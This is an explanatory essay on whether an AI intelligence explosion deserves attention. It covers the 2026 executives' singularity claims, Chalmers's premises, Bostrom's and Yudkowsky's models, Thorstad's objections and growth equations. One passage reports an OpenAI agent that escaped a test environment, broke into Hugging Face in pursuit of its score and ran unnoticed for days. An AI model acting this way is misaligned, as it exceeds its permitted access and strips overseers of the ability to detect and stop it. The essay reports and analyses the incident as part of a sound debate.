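# Does the AI singularity deserve serious attention? The case for an intelligence explosion and the case of its critics

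## What "singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "fast take-off" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven change outruns the human ability to predict or control it. In the version most debated now, the cause is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do AI research. AI helps build better AI, the improved system does the same work faster, and years of progress happen within months. Writers call this acceleration an intelligence explosion. Mathematicians discussed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, novelists and futurists later popularized it, and in 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies announced that it had begun or was near.

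Four loose groups take part in the dispute. Rationalists are the community around the website LessWrong, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is their best-known member. They try to reason better by attaching explicit probabilities to their beliefs, and they have discussed the dangers of superhuman AI since the 2000s. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out where money and effort do the most good. Part of that movement gives priority to the risks of advanced AI, and it shares many members with the rationalists. Technology critics are scholars, journalists and activists who study the harms of technology and the power it gives its owners. Many regard talk of a singularity as speculation or marketing. Left accelerationists want the left to take over capitalist technology, especially automation, and develop it further to get beyond capitalism. They welcome machines that replace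 human labour, but many reject the singularity as a myth.

### Three claims under one name

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, popularized the term in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. His case starts from exponential trends, in which a quantity doubles at roughly regular intervals. Some of the usual examples, listed in LessWrong's entry on the term, include Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. If such trends continue, one can extrapolate them to predict when future advances will arrive. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives Kurzweil's dates as about 2029 for human-level AI and about 2045 for a merger of humans with computers. The term fits this claim rather badly, since an exponential curve never reaches infinity in finite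 time and so has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

A different claim is that at some point prediction fails. It goes back to a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by a fellow mathematician and friend, recalled talk of technological progress so rapid that it seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's sentence doesn't mention thinking machines, as Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, noticed when he gave the word its modern sense. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made intelligence greater than ours the essential feature, whether it came from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Once such minds drive events, Vinge argued, "our models must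 be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had already met this problem, because the harder they tried to extrapolate, the sooner they reached a point they could not see past.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, though philosophers have since disputed how certain this is. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An intelligence explosion in Good's sense is a feedback loop,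 and it requires neither a smooth curve of progress nor a limit to human foresight.

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the literature along these lines and complained that people mix up the three ideas. Yudkowsky observed that the ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what computers will do in 2099 contradicts Vinge, who denies that anyone can know. The forecast also contradicts Good, whose loop would have broken the old trend long before then.

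Each claim can also be true without the others. If computing power keeps doubling every two years until 2060, but human engineers do all the design work and the machines remain useful tools, Kurzweil would be right about steady growth, but there would be no self-improvement loop and people could still plan ahead. If progress in chips stops, but biologists find a treatment that raises human intelligence far above its present range, the few people treated might take society in directions that nobody else can foresee. This would not require an exponential trend or, if the treatment works only once, a self-improvement loop. If AI takes over AI research, makes five years of progress in six months and then runs short of chips, that would be an intelligence explosion. It would break the smooth curve, but outsiders might still foresee a good deal about it, just as a weak chess player who cannot guess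 a grandmaster's next move can be confident that the grandmaster will win.

So an argument against one claim may not count against the others. Good's mechanism could still work even if Kurzweil's dates prove wrong, and a chart of falling computing costs is not evidence that machines can redesign themselves.

### From AGI to take-off

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all such work. Both terms require breadth, so a program that can only play chess is neither, even if it beats every human. Vinge also distinguished a mind of human quality that runs very fast, which he called weak superhumanity, from a mind of a better kind. Speed can make up for quality only to a point. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for the equivalent of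 a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next system. It comes in degrees, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them. A weak form already exists when a programmer uses a model to write code for its successor. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reserved the full version for AI that can repeatedly help to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance, and reported that the industry had not achieved it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same distinction in June 2025, when he called the use of AI in research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and conceded that it differs from a system that updates its own code entirely by itself.

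An intelligence explosion is one possible result of self-improvement. It is a large AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Self-improvement could also peter out if each improvement made the next one harder to find. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought acknowledge that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and their paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets no threshold. They also point out that an explosion need not keep accelerating. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, the result could still count as an intelligence explosion.

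Take-off is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. A fast take-off lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. Both terms describe how long the transition takes, regardless of when it begins, so AGI could arrive in 2060 and still take off within a week. A fast take-off doesn't strictly require recursive self-improvement, since human researchers might stumble on a single very large advance. Even a slow take-off could leave governments little time to respond, since five years is enough for a parliament to pass perhaps one major law.

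How quickly a loop can turn depends on what somebody has to build on each round. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops:

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Main delay on each round |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other code | About three months to train a new leading model, much less for adjustments after training |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to fit the new technology into factories and print a stock of chips |
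| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots that mine materials and build and run factories | Years to build new factories |

A software intelligence explosion would run on the first loop alone, with a roughly fixed stock of chips. It could be the quickest kind because a company can copy better code onto every machine it owns, whereas a better chip design is of little use until a manufacturer has produced the chips in quantity. Davidson and colleagues also expect it to come first, because software work is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to the workflows they would want to automate. Even so, three months per round is hard to reconcile with an overnight change, unless most of the gains come from adjusting existing models or AI shortens the training itself. If software gains turned out too weak to sustain an explosion, the slower loops might still produce one through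 better and more plentiful chips, over a longer period and with far more visible construction.

### The announcements of 2026

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, closed a presentation at Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Elon Musk posted on X on 22 July that "we are in the Singularity". In a podcast released on 25 July, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

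Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, objected in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the word. He tried several definitions and found that none fitted. Technology has not escaped human control, because people can still switch the systems off, and nobody has merged with a computer in the way Kurzweil described. For Good's machine, Marcus listed ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his count, the systems of that summer could do at most two.

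The charge of vagueness is mostly fair, though Hassabis is a partial exception. He explained in an interview after the conference that the singularity, as he interprets the term, "means the era that we're in" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*). This loose definition does not quite fit his metaphor, since a climber in the foothills has not yet reached the mountain. He was clearer in a remark that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) recorded in June, when he predicted that in ten years people would look back on the present and see that they had been standing in the foothills.

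If "singularity" means exponential progress, Altman and Musk are right, but their claim would have been true for decades. Altman seems to lean towards this meaning. The News International's *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as ‘terrifying’* reported his view that AI has followed an exponential curve with no single tipping point. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, avoids the word and prefers "the AI exponential".

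If the word means Good's loop, the claim was at best partly true. Axios noted that in August 2026 people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, countered Altman with his own recent forecast that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Musk's other argument, that AI is "already superhuman at many things", is correct but irrelevant here, since even a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic.

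Vinge's horizon is the hardest sense to test. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns, may notice nothing at that moment because everything nearby looks the same. On this view, the fact that daily life in 2026 seems normal doesn't prove that the crossing is still ahead. But the comparison doesn't support Altman either, because nobody is in a position to announce a crossing that nobody can detect. People can observe how far the loop has closed, and there Bostrom saw only "first stirrings", partly because current systems cannot keep learning.

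Shivam similarly argues that recursive self-improvement is a threshold one can check, because a system either does it or does not. That is too simple, since there are many degrees between a coding assistant and a laboratory without people. In TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), for example, two South African experts both took recursive self-improvement as the test but reached different verdicts. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at the firm Bridge Capital, thought that AI had passed it, because Anthropic's model Claude would design and write the next Claude with human oversight "only at the edges". Benjamin Rosman, a professor of computer science at Wits University, disagreed.

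Sidley also cited an incident that July, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is evidence about control more than self-improvement. The agent was pursuing a score that humans had set for it and built no successor, as TechCentral observed. But it ran unhindered for days because nobody knew what it was doing. This counts against Marcus's assurance that people can always switch the systems off, because they first have to know that there is something to switch off.

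### Possible, likely, soon, good

People who argue about the singularity often confuse whether an intelligence explosion is possible with how likely it is. Whether it is possible depends on facts about intelligence, computing and research. How likely it is also depends on human choices, since governments or companies might stop short of building the systems that would start it. Vinge went straight from possibility to certainty when he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that automation brings such great economic and military advantages that a law against it merely ensures that a competitor gets there first. He may be right, but this is a political premise, and a reader could accept everything he wrote about machines and still doubt it.

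How soon this might happen is a separate question. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century, and Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Good's forecast was wrong, which is a reason to trust his timing less but does not show that such a machine is impossible.

Writers also disagree about whether an explosion would help or harm humanity. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, allowed for both "a Utopia" and "the extermination of the human race", and thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1965 he wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge, who accepted much the same mechanism, listed human extinction among the possible results and suggested that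 it might not be the most frightening one. Views on danger do not follow from views on timing. Altman believes that the singularity is here and expects it to be "hugely positive". Marcus thinks superintelligence is unlikely this decade, yet warns that without much better safety work it could escape human control when it comes.

The claim that an intelligence explosion deserves serious attention is therefore much weaker than the claim that it will happen. Residents of an earthquake zone pay for stronger buildings without believing that a great earthquake will strike this year, and a one-in-ten chance of an event on the scale that Good described would justify a lot of research and planning. A critic who shows that the explosion is improbable has not shown that people can ignore it. But the weaker claim needs more support than the fact that an explosion is conceivable, because nobody can prepare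 for every disaster that someone can imagine. Its proponents have to describe a mechanism that could plausibly work, show that the probability is well above zero, and identify something that attention now could change.

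## The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion

Good needed only three sentences to argue that a machine able to design machines would set off an intelligence explosion, and for more than forty years academic philosophers paid little attention. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, then rebuilt his reasoning as an argument with numbered premises, so that opponents would have to say exactly which step they reject. In slightly simplified wording, it runs:

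1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is such AI, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon afterwards be superintelligence.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

For Chalmers, a superintelligence must exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon afterwards" means within decades, although he thought the later steps might take only years. Showing that superintelligence cannot arrive overnight would therefore not refute him. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 somewhere above one half, but he would have been surprised to see it by 2040.

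Each premise also includes the condition that there are no defeaters, which Chalmers limits to things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, an energy shortage and a decision not to build such systems. Without some limit, the argument would be empty, because anything that kept superintelligence from arriving would count as a defeater. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was unwillingness or deliberate prevention. Cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, generally agreed when he discussed the subject with them that the government would not block such research, because a foreign power might then get there first.

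### From human-level AI to something better

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, in the sense of a system of parts that obey physical laws, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. That simulation would be human-level AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. The evolutionary argument is the weaker of the two. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that beings who wonder how intelligence arose can exist only where it did arise, so its appearance on Earth may have been extraordinary luck. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which responds to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers accepted enough of this objection to rest the premise mainly on brain simulation.

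The best-known philosophical objections to AI do little to weaken the case for an intelligence explosion. John Searle argued that a program could behave just like a person and still understand nothing. Chalmers answers that his own argument depends only on behaviour, since a machine that produced superintelligent science or weapons would transform the world whether or not it understood them. Roger Penrose held that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary program can reproduce. Even if he is right, engineers could in principle build a machine that uses the same processes.

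The second premise depends on how people first make human-level AI, because some methods cannot produce anything more intelligent. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but no refinement of it will make children more intelligent than every human before them. Likewise, improving a brain simulation only makes it a more accurate copy. With machine learning, however, developers can improve the algorithm or extend the training. To reject the premise, one would have to hold that human intelligence is at or near a ceiling, or that our ability to build intelligence happens to stop at exactly the human level. Chalmers finds both ideas implausible. Evolution had to fit the brain into a skull and run it on a limited food supply, so it is hard to see why any ceiling it reached would also apply to computers.

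### The proportionality thesis

Good's feedback loop first appears in the third premise. Chalmers adds that each machine exceeds its maker by at least as much as the first machine exceeded the people who built it, so enough generations lead to superintelligence.

This reasoning depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which states that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, a machine could be more intelligent than the people who made it and yet barely able to improve on itself. Suppose intelligence starts at a level of 100 and the first machine is 10% better. Intelligence then grows without limit if every later generation also improves on its predecessor by 10%, but levels off if each gain is half the size of the one before.

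| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Gains halve (10%, 5%, 2.5%, ...) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

With constant gains, the level passes a hundred times its starting value in the 49th generation and keeps rising without limit. With halving gains, it approaches a limit about 21% above the start, even though every machine is better than the last.

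Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, raised this objection to Chalmers, arguing that a series of shrinking steps reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that the steps in his argument cannot shrink, because he had defined each as at least as large as the first. This is logically correct, but it doesn't help him much, because the definition leaves open whether a machine that can take the next full-sized step will exist at all.

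Diminishing gains do not always produce a ceiling either. If the gains were 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, each being 10% divided by the generation number, intelligence would rise without limit but take more than 600 generations to double. So the practical question is how large the gains are over the range that matters. Chalmers points out that the thesis need not hold for all systems or all the way to infinity, as long as it holds for one kind of system over perhaps the first hundred generations.

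His direct evidence for the thesis is thin. He observes that Alan Turing had only a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average human, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two criticisms of this example, and both seem right. The example samples a single moment at the very beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that the returns stay high later on. It also confuses intelligence with design ability, because some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers.

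Chalmers partly answers the charge of confusion by also stating the argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires some ability that increases the power to create systems with more of that same ability. Programming is a plausible candidate, because better programmers may write programs that are better at programming. Other abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, must also improve along with it. This version avoids some disputes about what intelligence is and is also testable.

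A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences proposed a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is a teacher who surpasses every existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, although the argument has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the capacity of the human brain limits what any pupil can absorb. Machines may escape that limit because a designer can enlarge them. But the parody shows that the form of Good's argument is not enough to establish its conclusion, and that its defenders need to explain why designing AI differs from teaching.

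Chalmers offers a second argument in case AI designs stop improving. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, who are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop this process, but large numbers of very fast programs might still achieve a great deal. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Such a being would be far beyond us even if none of its individual thoughts were better than a human's. This differs slightly from the conclusion of the original argument, but the difference may not matter to people who have to live alongside such a being.

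### Bostrom's ratio and Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* approaches the same problem through a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the amount of such effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Early on, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. At a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system begins to supply most of it, and from then on every gain in its intelligence increases the effort that goes into the next one.

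How fast intelligence then grows depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant while the system does its own design work, intelligence grows exponentially. If it falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster still. In Bostrom's illustration of this second case, a system that had been doubling its capacity every 18 months needs only 7.5 months for the next doubling, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and would reach infinity at 18 months. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Sebastian Benthall, 2017) works out a less dramatic case. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel and growth is only linear. Benthall wrongly thought that Bostrom had overlooked rising recalcitrance. Bostrom allowed for a moderate rise and argued that a fast take-off could still happen if optimisation power grew quickly enough.

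Bostrom expected the effort put into improving the system to grow quickly, because a promising project attracts money and researchers even before the crossover, when the system takes over the work. He also expected recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, to be low around the human level. A project could simply buy more computers or let its machine read the whole internet. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group, lays this argument out in ten steps and marks the assumptions that Bostrom left unstated. One of them, that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence, is close to what he had to prove.

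A participant in the same discussion asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before it reached the human level. The question remains a good one, since developers have trained language models on vast amounts of online text from early on. Any easy improvement available before AI reaches the human level will probably be used up on the way there and cannot then drive the take-off from that level.

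The crossover may also be further away than it sounds. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google as an example. If its search engine became 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, the company would save 0.05% of its time, and the next improvement would arrive only that much sooner. This feedback is negligible until the product does a large part of the work of making it.

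Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated self-improvement as an investment and asked how much further improvement a system gains when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself. He illustrated why the answer matters with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on how many new neutrons each neutron led to on average. If that number is below one, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's reactor it reached 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes, which was slow enough for people to follow and stop. Output grew this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same factor, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

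Yudkowsky described three possible futures, depending on the return on self-improvement. A return below one leads to a fizzle, in which even millions of artificial geniuses accomplish little more than one would because the easy discoveries are gone. A return slightly above one leads to what he called combustion, a gradual acceleration of the whole economy that leaves people some time to react. Only a return far above one on short timescales leads to an explosion, in which a single system might improve its own software and acquire more computers before anybody builds a new chip factory.

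Yudkowsky favoured the explosion hypothesis, partly because of human evolution. If each gain in intelligence were drastically harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans should have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. Moreover, the people who produced all the compound growth since the invention of farming could not reinvest the proceeds in larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could. The evolutionary evidence suggests that gains in intelligence did not become steeply harder between apes and humans, but it does not show what happens above the human level. It also provides no example of the feedback loop Good described, because natural selection did not become a better designer as brains improved.

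Yudkowsky presented the wider record as mixed. A chess program's rating rises only linearly as its computing power grows exponentially. In the chip industry, by contrast, exponentially growing investment produced exponential growth in transistor counts, which doubled faster than the investment did. He warned against choosing the precedent that suits one's prior opinion, and proposed models of the underlying causes that would have to fit all of these cases.

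### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He defines the singularity hypothesis as a sustained period of accelerating growth in the intelligence of self-improving AI, continuing until the machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In a working paper with the same title, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions behind this hypothesis "implausible". In the published version he calls them "undersupported", a more modest claim that is easier to defend.

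Thorstad first objects that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that growth which keeps accelerating over such a range is extraordinary because fast growth so often levels off. A well-known 1960 model projected that world population, which had been growing ever faster, would become infinite in 2026. By 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The demand for evidence is reasonable, but the amount required depends on how much one claims. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns of a century of technological progress in a few years, and an acceleration of that size could end in a plateau and still be momentous. Thorstad also counts a claim as extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, but he needs his other objections to show that this probability is low. The demand for evidence weakens the third premise insofar as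 Chalmers predicts machines as far beyond us in intelligence as we are beyond mice, and it does not affect the first two premises.

The next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The fish that are easiest to catch go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Thorstad argues that better researchers do not remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problem and not in the person or machine working on it.

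The strongest answer came from commenters on Riley Harris's summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. One of them pointed out that standard economic models already assume that ideas get harder to find, and still predict explosive growth if AI can do most useful work and the proceeds pay for more AI workers, because the supply of researchers then grows faster than the difficulty. A defender of the paper responded that Thorstad had never called diminishing returns decisive, and that economic growth is a different subject from machine intelligence. The second point is rather weak, since technology is the main source of long-run growth. The proportionality thesis, taken as a claim about each machine's talent, looks doubtful once the easy ideas are gone. The third premise could still hold if the number and quality of AI researchers grow fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty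 of their work, but that depends on quantities that no philosopher has derived from first principles.

Bottlenecks raise a separate problem, because one slow step can hold up an otherwise fast process. If nine-tenths of a computation became instantaneous and the last tenth stayed the same, the whole would run only ten times faster. Thorstad doubts that every step in improving AI can be sped up at once, particularly where the work involves mines, factories and power stations. Commenters on the forum replied that similar reasoning would have wrongly ruled out the superhuman chess programs that already exist. They also noted that one input can often replace another. For example, a laboratory short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about his reactor, arguing that an intelligent system will look for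 a way around whatever is slowing it down, whereas uranium bricks do not try to push a control rod out again.

The search for a way around an obstacle may fail, and some steps, such as long experiments, may have no substitute. But even if the bottleneck in Thorstad's example could not be removed, research would still be ten times faster than it is now, which could already count as an intelligence explosion in the sense that Davidson and colleagues use. So the objection mainly weakens the claim of "soon afterwards" in the third premise and, to a lesser extent, in the second.

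Physical limits are the least controversial of the obstacles. Thorstad mentions transistors only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, circuits that overheat, and chip factories that cost billions. Benthall adds that software has limits too. A program that makes predictions can't be more than perfectly accurate or run faster than its hardware permits, so it eventually needs better chips or more data from the outside world to improve. These limits rule out infinite growth, which Chalmers had also ruled out. But neither Thorstad nor Benthall shows that the limit lies near the human level, and Thorstad says that his reasons for scepticism do not make the hypothesis physically impossible. The third premise is therefore false if it means growth without limit, but weaker versions can still hold if the limit is high enough.

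Thorstad's fifth objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If that holds generally, steady exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

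Better software also improves performance, though. Yudkowsky compared IBM's Deep Blue, which had a chess rating of around 2,700, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 on roughly a fifth of the computing power. Also, a fixed gap in chess ratings corresponds to a fixed chance of winning, so a linear rise in rating means that each new program beats the last as reliably as the last beat its predecessor, which is not obviously slow progress. Chalmers had already admitted that, for any scale of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. Thorstad's objection depends on the choice of scale in the same way. It seriously weakens the proportionality thesis as a claim about adding computers, but settling the matter would require measuring research output instead of a score on a chosen scale.

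### Evidence or restatement?

Thorstad also objects that some of Bostrom's supporting examples only restate the core hope of the hypothesis. Bostrom suggests that a single clever insight into software might produce superintelligence in one leap, or that an AI whose general reasoning overtook its specialised skills might use that reasoning to improve itself rapidly. Both are possible, but anyone who doubts that AI will suddenly improve itself will doubt these scenarios for the same reasons, so they add no evidence.

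Thorstad is more critical of Bostrom's historical argument. Bostrom assumed that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement was getting easier. But according to economists Thorstad cites, the research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which suggests that improvement was getting harder.

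Bostrom offered his equations as illustrations and used them to claim only that feedback after the crossover tends to make take-off faster than it would otherwise be. A story about a sudden insight can also rebut the claim that a fast take-off is impossible, because one coherent example is enough. But it cannot show that a fast take-off is likely, and Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate take-off was more likely than a slow one. Thorstad's charge of restatement therefore holds against that conclusion, which is the most important one. Yudkowsky's evidence from human evolution, which Thorstad does not discuss, is not a restatement, but it covers only the range below the human level. The third premise therefore has a mechanism that could work, but very little evidence of how strong its effect would be.

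### Which premises need evidence

The first two premises are now fairly secure. Thorstad accepts something close to the first for the sake of argument, and McDermott, one of about seven outright sceptics among the 26 commentators on Chalmers's article, was willing to grant that AI could exceed the human level. Rejecting these premises requires holding that the brain does something no artificial system can do, or that humans happen to be near the top of what is possible. The condition that nothing prevents the process is different, since evidence for it has to come from politics and economics.

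Informed people disagree mainly about the third premise. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers that Thorstad cites, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, yet more than half gave a chance above 40% to a weaker version of the explosion argument. Chalmers thought that the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it. Further reflection is unlikely to settle the matter without measurements of how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one and how fast the work gets harder in the meantime. These measurements would have to cover several rounds of improvement, since constant gains and halving gains can both start at 10%.

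## The mathematics of self-reinforcing progress

Models of an intelligence explosion usually reduce the strength of the feedback to a single number. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, on some scale where it makes sense to speak of doubling. The standard equation is

dA/dt = kA^n

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant, and the exponent n describes how strongly the current level of A affects its further rise. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(n−1). The sign of n − 1 determines whether this rate rises, falls or stays constant as A increases.

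If n is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and each doubling takes longer than the last. With n = 0, for example, A rises in a straight line, and with n = ½ it rises roughly with the square of time. If n is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and A doubles at equal intervals, like money at compound interest. If n is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite period, and A reaches infinity on a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

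*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) labels the three cases fizzling out, knife-edge exponential growth and self-sustaining acceleration. Even in the fizzling-out case, A never stops growing. With n = 0.8, it eventually grows with the fifth power of time. A simple power of A cannot produce the ceiling in McDermott's objection, so anyone who expects a ceiling has to add it to the equation separately.

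World population once seemed to follow the n > 1 case. The 1960 model that Thorstad cites as a warning came from the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. In their equation the growth rate rose almost in proportion to the number of people, which makes n about 2, and population became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. A mathematical biologist told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the curve was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and population fell behind it only from about 1993, partly because birth rates declined. So a curve of this kind can fit two thousand years of data and then fail within a few decades,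 because n can change.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

To say anything about where n comes from, one needs a model of research. Most recent work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ reflects how people who work at the same time get in one another's way or make the same discovery twice. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%. The exponent β reflects how ideas get harder to find, which Thorstad illustrates with his fishing pond. With β = 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve by about 24%.

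If the number of researchers stays fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so progress slows. Jones explained the steady exponential progress of the past by growth in the number of researchers, which offset the increasing difficulty. If research labour keeps doubling at regular intervals, A eventually doubles λ/β times for each doubling of labour. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. With the values above, r is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

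Now suppose that AI does all the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper by an Oxford philosopher that appeared in August, sets out the substitution that closes the loop. If C is the computing power devoted to research and A is the efficiency of the software, then L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

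dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, C^λ is constant, and the equation has the same form as the first one, with n = 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore accelerates when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is greater than 1. (Ord uses r for the exponent n, so his values of r are not comparable with these.) Each doubling of A now doubles the research workforce, which brings r further doublings of A. When r is above 1, each doubling leads to more than one further doubling, much as each neutron in Fermi's reactor had to lead to at least one more.

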